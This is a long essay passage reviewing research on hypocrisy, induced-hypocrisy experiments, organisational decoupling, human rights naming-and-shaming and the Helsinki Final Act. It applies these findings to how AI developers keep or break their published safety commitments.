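People punish broken promises, but speakers may still have a reason to promise more than they can deliver. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared people who say "It is never okay to lie" with people who say "It is sometimes okay to lie", when both then tell equivalent lies. The first speaker is a hypocrite, while the second has acted consistently with his words. Across six studies with a total of 3,545 participants, using written scenarios and economic games, people generally judged the second speaker more harshly.

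The differences were moderate. In the first five studies, the absolutist's moral ratings were 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations higher. With a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, the average rating for an absolutist would be higher than about 69% of the ratings for flexible speakers. Few participants believed that lying is always wrong. According to Huppert's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, even people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable rated the hypocrite more favorably.

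Huppert and colleagues argue that listeners use a speaker's stated view of honesty to predict future conduct. When someone who has said that lying is always wrong tells a lie, listeners find the statement less convincing, but they still think the speaker cares about honesty and will probably be honest next time. They expect more lies from a speaker who has said that lying is sometimes acceptable. Speakers seem to anticipate this reaction. American local officials surveyed by the researchers predicted that constituents would trust them more if they endorsed absolute honesty and then lied than if they admitted to flexible views and told the same lie.

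A developer making a safety commitment faces a similar choice. It can say that it will never deploy a model above a certain level of risk, or that it will usually avoid doing so but may make exceptions under competitive pressure. The second statement may describe its intentions more accurately, but these findings suggest it would earn less trust than the absolute promise, even among people who later saw the developer break that promise. This gives developers an incentive to overpromise, which leads to broken promises later.

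The flexible speakers also fared worse than people who took no position on honesty. Since Jordan and colleagues found that silent wrongdoers fare better than ordinary hypocrites, silence seems safest for anyone who expects to fall short. But a company cannot easily stay silent when a government has invited it to a summit and asked it to sign safety commitments.

The reward for absolute statements may not extend to promises about oneself. In a supplementary test, Huppert and colleagues had a politician say, "As a politician, I would never lie". The absolute statement no longer had a significant advantage in moral ratings or voting intentions. Safety commitments are promises about the speaker's own conduct, so this result may apply to them better than the main result does.

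These results seem to clash with the forgiveness that honest hypocrites received, but the speakers took different positions. An honest hypocrite endorses the standard and admits to missing it, whereas Huppert's flexible speaker says the standard has exceptions. Like the honest hypocrite, a developer could admit "we should have run these tests and did not", or, like the flexible speaker, it could argue that the tests are sometimes unnecessary. Anthropic's 2026 revision has elements of both, since it kept the stricter safeguards as recommendations. The experiments give little basis for predicting how its readers, who had already seen the stronger promise, would react.

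### Reminding hypocrites of their own failures

Critics who name and shame a company hope that it will close the gap between its commitments and its conduct. Something like this does happen to individuals, and the usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. In Leon Festinger's original theory, as *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises it, this discomfort motivates people to remove the conflict. Someone who objects to the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner could give up pork, or she could decide that family dinners matter more to her than the meat industry.

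Experimenters produce this discomfort with a procedure called induced hypocrisy. Participants advocate a standard they already accept, then recall times they failed to meet it. Stone, Aronson and colleagues used it in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994). They divided 72 sexually active students into four equal groups. One group recorded a speech urging others to use condoms and also recalled times when they had not used them. A second group only made the speech, a third only recalled their failures, and a fourth only received information about the risks. All the students could then buy condoms cheaply. Of those who made the speech and recalled their failures, 83% bought some, compared with 50% of those who only recalled their failures, 44% of those who only received information and 33% of those who only made the speech.

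Advocating the standard therefore did not by itself improve behaviour. The difference between 33% and 44% is only two people in groups of 18, too small to show that the speech made behaviour worse, as Brunsson might have predicted. The large effect appeared only when students had both endorsed the standard in public and faced their own record, which fits the entrapment argument.

Later research supports the general effect but leaves its mechanism uncertain. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the procedure strengthened people's intentions to behave better and improved their behaviour, compared with control groups. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether dissonance was responsible. Recalling one's failures could also work without any advocacy, which makes the promise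 look less essential than it did in the condom experiment.

Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, compared 16 studies that made the standard highly salient with 19 that made it only weakly salient. The effect of induced hypocrisy was moderate in the first group and weak or statistically undetectable in the second. Reminding people of their failures seems to work better when they have a clear standard in mind. If organisations respond in a similar way, a vague safety commitment would make criticism less effective, as well as protecting the company from charges of hypocrisy.

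People's promises can also change more than their actions. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022), in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, ran an experiment on discrimination with 80 white students in France. Some learned that most students at their university disapproved of discrimination, some that most did not discriminate, and some learned both facts. All of these students then recalled times when they had avoided, criticised or stared at a foreign person. A control group did neither. The researchers asked everyone how long they would spend handing out flyers for an anti-discrimination association. The control group offered an average of 10.5 minutes, and the students who had learned both facts offered an average of 45.

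The students also played a computer game in which they threw a ball to other players, one of whom was Black. Those who had received both kinds of information threw him the ball about 32% of the time, against 30% in the control group, and the predicted pattern across the four groups was not statistically significant. The students who had received both kinds of information did include him sooner and hesitate less. Offering 45 minutes for flyers is closer to making a new promise than to keeping one, and a developer that responds to criticism with a new pledge may likewise have changed its conduct only a little.

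People can also relieve the discomfort by making excuses. *Consistent or inconsistent?*, on environmental behaviour, notes that no earlier study had used the procedure to find out which rationalisations people use. Experimenters usually measured improvement and made it easy, for example by offering cheap condoms within the next few minutes. Few developers get such a convenient opportunity. A developer might excuse itself by reinterpreting its commitment, and we can learn little from these experiments about when it would do that rather than reform. Good deeds don't reliably lead to more good deeds either. Ferguson (2024) reviews research that includes work on moral licensing, in which people feel free to behave worse because of an earlier good act.

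### From a laboratory to a company

Only the people in a company can feel discomfort about its hypocrisy. If one of them writes the promise, another skips the test and a third answers the press, possibly none of them feels like a hypocrite. They could still feel dissonance indirectly, since people can feel uneasy when a member of their own group acts inconsistently. Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues (2024), in *Vicarious Dissonance*, combined 24 studies of this effect, with 16,769 participants, and found an average of 0.41 standard deviations, which fell to about 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect this small seems unlikely to change a company's conduct by itself, though employees who judge their own firm have more at stake than participants in an experiment.

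Participants in an induced-hypocrisy experiment recall their own failures without being accused, usually with little to lose by admitting them. A developer learns of the gap between its commitments and its conduct from critics and reporters, in front of investors and possibly courts, and its lawyers may advise it to admit nothing. Public pressure might force a change that private discomfort would not, or it might make the company more defensive.

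Most of the audience studies measure what people think within minutes of reading about a person or firm, often an invented one they have no history with, so they capture perceived hypocrisy and anger much better than settled cynicism. Someone who writes an angry reply to Caterpillar is still engaged with the company. Lower interest in buying from a firm or working for it looks more like withdrawal, but it could disappear as soon as the firm corrected its conduct.

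An experiment could test this by showing participants a breach and, some weeks later, independent evidence that the company had fixed the problem. Sceptics and angry customers should raise their ratings of the company, while cynics should dismiss the evidence. Repeating this several times with the same participants and real companies would show whether broken promises gradually turn anger into cynicism.

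## Field studies inside organisations

Employees see much more of an organisation's conduct than its customers do, and they see it for years, whereas an experiment lasts a few minutes. Managers may also ask them to carry out the organisation's promises. Researchers who interviewed, surveyed or observed employees have found people losing faith in a promise, but also organisations that started to keep promises they had made for show.

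### High hopes at a cosmetics company

Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter (2021), in *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, studied a cosmetics company that had won awards as a pioneer of sustainability. The company's high aspirations had raised employees' moral expectations, and when it fell short, some employees judged it hypocritical, although it was more committed to sustainability than most firms. Employees who take a company's ideals seriously may press it to improve, as defenders of aspirational talk hope, but they also have more reason to be disappointed.

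Employees could disagree about whether the same shortfall was hypocrisy. Lauriano and colleagues explain this by distinguishing consequentialist judgement, which looks at results, from deontological judgement, which looks at motives and duties. Suppose a company introduces refillable bottles and hardly any customers refill them. An employee who judges by results sees a green promise that saved little plastic. Her colleague who judges by motives may forgive the failure if he thinks managers sincerely tried. But if the bottles had succeeded and he learned that the marketing department had wanted them only for an advertisement, he might be the one who complained.

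A developer trying to regain its staff's trust after a breach would therefore need more than one kind of evidence. Better test results might satisfy engineers who judge the company by results, but those who judge it by motives might be persuaded only if it had delayed a profitable release when nobody outside was watching. Interviews at one company can reveal these ways of reasoning, but not how common each one is among employees in general.

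### From disappointment to cynicism

Dean, Brandes and Dharwadkar gave the standard account of cynicism at work in *Organizational Cynicism* (1998). They define it as a negative attitude towards one's employer, made up of a belief that the organisation lacks integrity, negative feelings towards it, and a tendency to disparage it. Because this is an attitude to a particular employer rather than a personality trait, it can develop through experience and, at least in principle, fade. An employee disappointed by one broken promise may have negative feelings towards the organisation without believing that it lacks integrity.

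They did not regard cynicism as wholly bad for an organisation. Cynics may check colleagues who are tempted to put expediency before principle, because cynics don't assume that such behaviour will go unnoticed or that everyone means well. Cynics may therefore still be useful to reformers. A cynical employee might ignore the company's next safety framework but object loudly when a manager proposes to skip a test.

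Research on behavioural integrity addresses a narrower question, whether employees think their managers' words match their deeds. In *The Effects of the Perceived Behavioral Integrity of Managers on Employee Attitudes*, Davis and Rothstein (2006) pooled 12 studies and found an average correlation of 0.48 between perceived integrity and attitudes such as job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 66% of employees who rate their manager's integrity above the median would also have more positive attitudes than the median, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

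That is a strong association by the standards of workplace research, but it does not show that broken promises cause bad attitudes. Unhappy employees may remember more of their manager's broken promises, and a low salary or a bullying boss could lower both ratings. The employees were also rating managers they knew personally. An engineer may trust her own manager completely and still think the company's published commitments are worthless.

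Surveys that question the same people more than once can help establish which change came first. Babu, De Roeck and Raineri (2020), in *Hypocritical organizations*, used a cross-lagged design, which relates earlier answers to later ones. They proposed that employees who perceive hypocrisy come to see the firm's responsibility programmes as symbolic, and then volunteer less effort for them. They expected the effect to be stronger among people who regard their work as significant. Even with this design, something the survey left out, such as a round of layoffs, could cause employees both to perceive hypocrisy and to volunteer less.

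Hypocrisy may also spread by imitation. *Behavioral Pathways Linking Hypocritical Leadership to Knowledge Hiding in Healthcare*, a three-wave survey of nurses, draws on the theory that people learn how to behave by watching those in authority. If a supervisor praises honesty but acts dishonestly, nurses may conclude that ethical standards are conditional. They could copy the supervisor without becoming cynical. At an AI developer, a team that saw executives waive a safety requirement for an important launch might start waiving smaller ones.

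### Living with the gap

Many employees neither protest nor become cynical. For *The Procession Goes Inside* (2025), Murcia, del Rio and Annosi interviewed staff in a regional branch of a multinational consulting firm between January and April 2020. The firm, which they call HYDING, said that ethics and social responsibility informed every step of its work. But it kept its responsibility consultants in a separate unit from its main business, digital transformation.

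Murcia and her co-authors identified three ways staff reduced their discomfort. Some avoided information about the contradictions ("blinding"), some held outsiders responsible ("outsourcing"), and others told themselves that the firm's work would do good in the long run ("imagining"). Participants in the induced-hypocrisy experiments had an easy way to improve, but HYDING's consultants did not, since most of the consultants probably could not change how a multinational firm runs its projects.

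All three strategies have counterparts in an AI developer. An engineer might not read the safety evaluation of the model she is building. She might blame competitors for the pace of releases, or believe that her company's success will eventually make the whole industry safer. Either belief could be true, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a considered judgement from an excuse. But if enough employees think this way, managers hear little internal criticism and may mistake the quiet for agreement.

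Quiet employees can also do harm. Murcia and colleagues review research linking perceived hypocrisy to silence, withdrawal from responsibility programmes, and misleading acts that employees rationalised as protecting the company's reputation. Employees who mislead others for this reason are loyal to the company and help hide the gap between its commitments and its conduct.

A company's ideals may discourage criticism. In *Conscience as control*, Costas and Kärreman (2013) drew on material from two management consultancies and argued that talk of responsibility controls staff by creating an idealised picture of the company, to which employees attach their own conscience and ambitions. One risk they discuss is "ethical sealing", a term which suggests that the idealised picture closes off moral questions. Another is cynical distancing, in which people keep working for the company but privately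 detach themselves from what it says. This cynicism may not harm the employer, at least for a while, because the work still gets done.

### When a ceremony becomes practice

Recoupling, the later enforcement of a policy once kept for show, can be unpleasant. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) draws on two years of observation in an American city primary school. The school had endorsed accountability, the principle that schools should answer for their results, while teachers largely ran their classrooms as they saw fit. A new principal then began to monitor classrooms and enforce accountability. The teachers described what followed as "turmoil". They had lost a familiar order in which they knew what their work meant and what others expected of them.

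By the definitions used for AI developers, this was conduct reform, since practice moved closer to policy, but it also caused distress and conflict. The teachers were used to the freedom the gap gave them, and enforcement felt to them like a breach of how the school had always worked. Researchers at an AI developer might react similarly if a safety framework that had never delayed anything suddenly delayed their project, even if they had supported the framework in principle. Low morale after a reform is therefore weak evidence that the reform is a sham.

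Enforcement can also leave everyday teaching unchanged. Duncan describes school principals who had to carry out teacher evaluations required by the state. To spare teachers stress, principals often allowed or even helped them to put on a "dog and pony show", a lesson that followed district policy but differed from their everyday teaching. An inspector who relied on the formal evaluation would have counted the policy as a success.

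The principals in the two studies had similar authority, but one enforced the policy against her staff's wishes while the others protected their staff from it. The timing of inspections therefore matters for AI developers, because a company could apply every promised safeguard to the model an outside evaluator examines and fewer to the models its own engineers use daily. Unannounced checks or continuous records would be harder to stage.

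In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik found a slower route to reform at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal, rule-based procedure for allocating its budget, but officials went on allocating money at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who could operate the procedure. These newcomers believed in it, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to use it to allocate money.

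The agency changed without being shamed into it. Its leaders wanted a convincing façade, and the people they brought in to create it later turned it into practice. A company that employs safety researchers mainly for its reputation could likewise end up with changes it didn't intend. But the change at the agency depended on the newcomers staying long enough to gain influence over the budget. If they had left in frustration after a year or two, the agency could have replaced them with people who were content to fill in the forms.

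The banks that adopted the Equator Principles faced more outside pressure, including from campaigners. Ten banks launched these voluntary rules in 2003 for large projects such as dams and pipelines. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), by Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, is the study behind the entrapment argument. They followed the competing stories that people in the field told about the rules. They argue that these stories gave the rules credibility and made it harder for banks to treat them as mere ceremony.

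Stories are fairly indirect evidence of conduct. A banker has good reason to describe his bank as increasingly committed, and a campaigner may prefer a story in which campaigning worked. The study therefore makes a better case for how entrapment could work than for how much it achieved. A better test of whether lending changed would compare the projects that banks rejected or altered before and after signing, preferably alongside those of similar banks that never signed.

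### Pretending and muddling through

Critics often assume that managers plan the gaps between a company's commitments and its conduct. To test how far this is true, Crilly and colleagues studied 17 multinational companies in seven sectors. They matched the companies in pairs or trios by industry, size and geographic reach. Each group included a company that carried out its responsibility policy and at least one that did so less fully. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, mostly from campaign groups and communities.

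They then gave each company a score of 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1 for how far it belonged to a category, such as companies whose managers agree about social responsibility. They used these scores to look for combinations of conditions that went with keeping or neglecting a policy. The method suits problems where no single cause is enough. For instance, disagreement among managers might do no harm when outsiders agree on what they want, but a lot of harm when they don't.

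Two combinations of conditions stood out. When managers knew much more than outsiders about what the company did, they responded deliberately, according to what they thought was in their interests. Crilly and colleagues call the deceptive response "faking it". Their example, from earlier research, is British American Tobacco, which had formal health and safety policies while labourers in Brazil and Kenya lacked protective clothing. When outsiders made conflicting demands, the outcome depended on whether managers interpreted the situation the same way. If they didn't, different parts of the company acted differently and a gap between policy and practice emerged without anyone planning it, which the researchers call "muddling through". One chemicals executive complained that "we can't manage everything from the center".

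AI developers know far more about their models and internal safeguards than outsiders do, which makes deception possible. They also face conflicting demands from governments, customers and investors, which can cause confusion. A breach of a safety commitment could therefore come from either, and the pattern of failures may help to tell which. If managers are deceiving outsiders, safeguards should be missing mainly where they are expensive and outsiders can't check. If managers are confused, one would expect some teams to neglect even cheap safeguards and others to do more than the policy requires.

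The remedies also differ. Outside certification or close collaboration with critics reduces what managers can hide. Some managers may welcome this, because a company that nobody can check struggles to prove that it is trustworthy. But neither gives a muddled company a common understanding of its own policy. For that, the researchers point to formal rules with sanctions, shared values and strong leadership. They cite the drug company Novo Nordisk, which names patients as its ultimate stakeholders, so its managers know whose interests come first when demands conflict.

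Public shaming might push a company that was faking compliance with its safety commitments to stop, if critics could see whether it had. If a company was falling short because it was disorganised, the same criticism might produce a burst of activity in the department that dealt with the press but change little elsewhere.

### Is consistency the right target?

Companies often respond to charges of inconsistency by standardising what they do. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared two companies whose responsibility programmes largely achieved their aims with two whose programmes did not. They used 81 interviews with managers and 70 reports, news articles and web posts. All four companies said that regulators put the most pressure on them, followed by society and then their peers, so outside pressure did not seem to explain the difference in results.

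In the more successful pair, a mining company and a water utility, managers found out what was happening at particular sites and adapted practices to what they learned. Athanasopoulou and colleagues call this the experimental approach. The other pair, a second mining company and a tobacco company, gathered information from across the business and used it to make practices uniform. The experimental companies had also involved a broad range of people in the programme and were confident that it was good for business. The other two involved fewer people and made a more defensive business case.

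"Consistency" here means doing the same thing everywhere, which is different from keeping a promise. A company can keep its promise to protect local communities in different ways at different mines. The researchers suggest that uniform practice may limit a company's worst effects, but that eliminating harm or doing some good takes experimentation. For an AI developer, this might mean fixed limits on what it will release and tests adapted to each model.

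The distinction also helps in judging excuses. xAI in effect argued for local adaptation when it said that people were unlikely to use its coding model as a general assistant. But the experimental companies learned what was happening before they adapted, while xAI relied on an expectation. Evidence of actual use would have been a much better argument for a different limit.

Four companies are limited evidence for a general rule. The researchers judged success by what managers and intended beneficiaries thought of the programmes, often taking the beneficiaries' views from newspapers or campaign groups. A tobacco company may also find it harder than a water utility to please its critics, however it runs its programme. The contrast between the two mining companies is more persuasive because they faced more similar problems.

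### Where reform took hold

Whether an organisation improved or its staff lost faith depended on more than their belief in its ideals. The cosmetics company's employees and Tilcsik's budget officials both took their ideals seriously, but the officials also operated the procedure they believed in, and they gradually gained influence over the agency. At HYDING, social responsibility staff sat in a separate unit while consultants elsewhere ran the firm's main projects. Similarly, an AI developer's safety staff are more likely to change its conduct if they can delay a release than if they can only report on it.

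Power to enforce a policy can make it work even when people don't much believe in it, as the primary school showed, but the result may be resentment or, where principals sympathise with their staff, a show of compliance for the inspector. The case of the Equator banks suggests that criticism can partly make up for a lack of formal power. Campaigners could not order a bank to refuse a loan, but they could keep asking why it had approved one. Inside a company, criticism requires people who notice the gap and feel able to mention it, and both silence and HYDING's "blinding" leave the company without such people.

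This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers worked in different countries and industries, asked different questions, and did not measure belief, power and room for criticism in the same way. A single case also cannot show how common its outcome is, and researchers may be more likely to study a ceremony that turns into practice than one that stays a ceremony for 20 years. In the study of 17 companies, seven implemented their policies to a high degree, but this is not a success rate because the researchers deliberately chose companies with contrasting records.

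Timing may matter as much as any of these conditions. Believers took years to change the government agency, whereas employees can lose faith in a company quickly. Murcia and colleagues cite research linking perceived hypocrisy to a stronger intention to quit. If the people who care most about a commitment leave first, as some safety researchers have left AI developers, the company loses the employees who might have made it keep its word.

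## Governments and companies held to their own words

When an organisation's own staff cannot make it keep a promise, outsiders may try by quoting its published principles back at it, as human rights campaigners have done to governments since the 1970s. Political scientists have compared the results of these campaigns across more than 100 countries, and business researchers have studied company boycotts in much the same way.

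### Quoting a principle back

Keck and Sikkink (1998) called this tactic accountability politics in *Activists Beyond Borders*, their book on campaigners who cooperate across borders. Campaigners use it to try to hold powerful actors to policies or principles those actors have already stated. Suppose a government has publicly condemned torture. Lawyers in the country collect testimony from prisoners, and if the courts ignore it, they pass it to an organisation abroad. That organisation publishes the testimony next to the government's own statement and asks friendly governments to raise the matter. Officials can't easily reply that torture is acceptable, because they have said the opposite, but they can deny the facts, make excuses or stop the torture.

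The principle need not be legally binding. Risse and Sikkink note in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices* that the delegates who adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 saw it as a statement of principles rather than a treaty.

Their chapter opens *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), in which Risse, Sikkink and Stephen Ropp set out the spiral model of how a repressive government may move through five stages. During repression, the government abuses people and keeps most information from leaving the country. If campaigners abroad learn enough to publicise the abuse, the government moves to denial and rejects the criticism as interference in its affairs. Then, perhaps to rescue an aid package, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing some prisoners, without changing its mind. These give its opponents at home more room to organise,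 and officials start arguing about whether they broke the rule instead of whether it applies to them. The norm gains prescriptive status when the government ratifies treaties and writes it into law, though abuses may continue. The last stage is rule-consistent behaviour, when officials follow the norm routinely. Teaching slides from the University of Oslo, *HR: Commitment & Compliance*, describe the stages as a continuum, and a government can stall or turn back at any point.

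An AI developer that publishes a safety framework starts at something like prescriptive status. It has accepted the norm on paper without the earlier struggle, so there may be no organised opponents ready to enforce the norm.

Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, acknowledge that when an authoritarian country's record improved in the cases behind the model, the cause was a change of regime and a move towards democracy in every case except Morocco. Campaigners had usually helped to replace the government that broke its word rather than persuading it to behave better. The nearest equivalent in a company would be a new chief executive or a new owner.

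### Treaties and practice in 153 states

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether governments that ratify human rights treaties treat people better. They followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and scored each state every year on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression). The scores were based on reports by the US State Department and, secondarily, Amnesty International. They related the scores to how many of six UN treaties the state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to, controlling for the state's past record, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy.

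Each additional treaty was associated with slightly worse practice (a coefficient of −0.069), and each additional membership in an organisation with slightly better practice (0.0003). These coefficients are on an underlying scale of respect for rights, not the five-point score, but they can be compared with each other. It would take about 230 memberships to offset one treaty, and the average state had 495. The previous year's score mattered much more than either, with a difference of one level counting about 21 times as much as a treaty.

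Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that many governments ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, decoupling their commitments from their conduct, and that the legitimacy they gain may shield them from further pressure. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties in the study by 1992, but its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. The treaties still helped establish human rights as a standard that campaigners could use against any government, which is why the two call their finding a "paradox of empty promises".

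The evidence that treaties did harm is the weaker part of this result. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the treaty coefficient shrank to −0.034, too small to distinguish from zero, while the coefficient for organisations held up. They also could not tell whether ratifying encouraged repression or merely failed to stop repression that was already getting worse. It seems safer to conclude that signing by itself did not help.

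Even that may depend on how abuse is measured. *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that monitors have become stricter, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse, so a government that behaves exactly as it did 20 years ago would now get a worse score. After correcting for this, Fariss found that states that had ratified the Convention against Torture had better records than states that had not. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a related bias, whether State Department reports said more about torture after a state ratified that convention, and found no clear pattern in a random sample of 15 states. Their check would not detect a standard that tightened slowly for all states. Comparisons of AI developers over several years have the same problem if critics keep learning where to look.

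### What follows public criticism

A government that ratifies a treaty has only promised to comply. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) examined what governments did after being accused of breaking such promises. For 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, she counted how many of three sources criticised each country in a given year: Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at the country's record the following year.

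Torture and disappearances tended to rise. Each additional source of criticism was associated with 0.047 points more torture on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to one criticised country in 21 moving up a level. Abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, tended to fall, though less clearly than summaries of the study suggest. In the basic model the fall was 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which could easily be chance. After three years it was 0.070 points and statistically significant.

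Hafner-Burton offers two explanations and found examples of both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, responded to foreign criticism with an easy reform, holding local elections, but cancelled its effect with violence, as his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting. Olusegun Obasanjo, whom Nigerians elected after Abacha's death, seems to have wanted reform and passed new laws, but he couldn't disarm the groups fighting each other in the Niger Delta. A company under pressure might likewise publish a new report because that is easy, but not build a promised safeguard because it is expensive or because nobody knows how.

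One of Hafner-Burton's results conflicts with the idea behind accountability politics, that criticism should work better on governments that have committed themselves by ratifying the relevant treaty. Each additional source of criticism went with a fall of 0.075 points in abuses of political rights among countries that had not ratified, but there was no such fall among those that had. The ratifiers may already have made the easy changes, or they may have answered critics by pointing to the treaty.

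All these figures have a selection problem, because the worst offenders tend to attract the most criticism. Suppose a government begins a crackdown that would raise abuses by three points, and criticism limits the rise to two. Anyone who compares abuses before and after the criticism will see a two-point rise and may conclude that the criticism backfired.

How serious this is depends on how campaigners choose their targets, and they don't always choose the worst governments. Of the 11 countries with the worst score for political terror in 2000, only three were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most, a group that also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Earlier research that Hafner-Burton cites found that Amnesty reports more on powerful countries. To separate the effect of criticism from the reasons for it, she looked for factors that would affect how much criticism a country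 received but not how repressive it was, such as the size of its armed forces and how often it missed votes at the UN. These predicted criticism poorly in her model of political terror, and a large army may well affect repression directly. Her results therefore don't settle whether criticism makes governments more violent, but they are evidence against the belief that publicity alone usually stops the violence.

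### Who else has to be pushing

Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, asked what has to accompany criticism of a government for it to work. They used a database of Reuters news reports to find occasions when any of more than 400 human rights organisations had criticised a government. The data covered about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, according to their summary for OpenGlobalRights, also titled *Shaming and blaming*. Criticism by these organisations had no effect on its own. It was associated with better treatment when many rights organisations were also active inside the country, or when other governments, international bodies or prominent individuals joined in, and the effect was strongest when both conditions held. Outside pressure mattered more than local activity and could work even in countries with no local groups.

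Earlier studies disagree partly because averaging over all cases mixes isolated press releases with broad campaigns. But other governments may join a campaign because they see that the target is about to give way. Their pressure would then be partly a sign of coming reform rather than a cause of it.

An accusation can also have more effect when an official body upholds it. Victims of abuse in some countries may complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose experts decide whether the government has violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Their decisions aren't legally binding, but *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner, 2023) found that repressive governments committed fewer of the most severe physical abuses immediately after a ruling against them. Complaints alone had no such effect, nor did rulings in the government's favour. The improvement was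 short-lived and came from cases in which a civil society organisation had represented the victim. Schoner thinks such organisations matter because they publicise the ruling.

If this carries over, AI developers' critics lack something useful, since no such committee could rule on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Exposure also affects what people believe, whatever the government does. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012), in *Makers and Shapers*, argue that worsening abuse will not by itself lower citizens' opinion of their government's record, because many do not hear about it. Human rights organisations supply the information. By informing people, a successful campaign may therefore lower trust well before it improves conduct.

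### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known example of governments held to their own words is the Helsinki Final Act, which began as a diplomatic success for the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe. Negotiations opened in 1973, and on 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania and Andorra, signed the Act. It contained the clause the Soviet Union wanted on the inviolability of frontiers. In exchange, at the insistence of Western European governments, the Soviet Union accepted a principle on respect for human rights and provisions on family reunification, travel and the exchange of information.

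Soviet leaders did not expect these clauses to cause them much trouble. The Final Act was not a treaty, and another of its principles ruled out intervention in a state's internal affairs. Many Americans thought that President Ford had accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe and got nothing in return. But the Act required governments to publish its text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full.

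In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises under the Helsinki Final Act. They gathered evidence of persecution and sent it to the other governments that had signed the Act. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 more than 240 Czechoslovak citizens signed Charter 77, which asked their government to respect the Final Act and two UN covenants that it had ratified and printed in its own law gazette. The signatories said they were not an opposition.

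The governments responded with arrests. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp followed by five of exile, and by 1982 so many members were in prison or abroad that the Moscow group dissolved itself. Czechoslovakia jailed the playwright Václav Havel and other Charter signatories. At that point, the promises seemed to have changed nothing, or to have helped the police identify people to arrest.

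But the Final Act provided for follow-up meetings, where the signatories reviewed each other's conduct. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and American campaigners founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. At Belgrade in 1977 and Madrid from 1980, Western diplomats raised the cases that the dissidents had documented. By the Vienna meeting, which began in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and hoped to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments would agree only if they saw progress, and the Soviet Union released political prisoners, stopped jamming foreign radio stations and let more people emigrate.

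Daniel Thomas (2001) argued in *The Helsinki Effect* that the human rights clauses of the Helsinki Final Act contributed substantially to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The clauses gave scattered critics a common text and Western governments a reason to listen to them. They also made repression more damaging to the governments that used it, and helped persuade reformers in Moscow that they would have to change how they treated their citizens if they wanted normal relations with the West. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite his work as a notable precedent for their argument that others can exploit an empty commitment.

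The fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 has strong rival explanations. The Soviet economy was stagnating, Poland and Hungary owed Western banks more than they could comfortably repay, and Gorbachev signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue his allies. The Polish trade union Solidarity, the largest opposition movement in the bloc, grew out of strikes that began in 1980 over meat prices and the dismissal of a worker, and drew heavily on the Catholic Church. Stephen Kotkin (2009), in *Uncivil Society*, argues that organised opposition outside Poland was tiny and that the communist establishments mostly collapsed on their own.

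The timing counts against Thomas's argument. The Final Act was in force from 1975, but the dissidents were losing until a new Soviet leader took office ten years later, so something else must explain why the change came when it did. Albania also counts against it, because it had refused to take part in the conference and its communist government fell too, though only after its neighbours had shown that this was possible. Helsinki better explains what happened once the governments weakened. Havel and other Charter signatories led the Czechoslovak negotiations in 1989 because they were already known, at home and abroad, as the people who had asked the state to keep its word. Gorbachev's concessions at Vienna also followed an agenda that the dissidents and the follow-up meetings had kept under discussion. The Final Act affected who replaced the governments that signed it and what the replacements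 demanded, but it probably did not bring those governments down.

The dissidents also show that distrust need not become cynicism. In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window without believing it, because everyone does and it keeps him out of trouble. The Charter's signatories trusted the government no more than the greengrocer did, but they acted as if its signature meant something, which most of their fellow citizens considered pointless or dangerous.

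### Boycotts and the replies to them

Companies depend on customers and investors in a way that governments don't, so publicity might affect them more directly. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) extends the spiral model to corporations, among others, and sociologists have collected statistics on boycotts.

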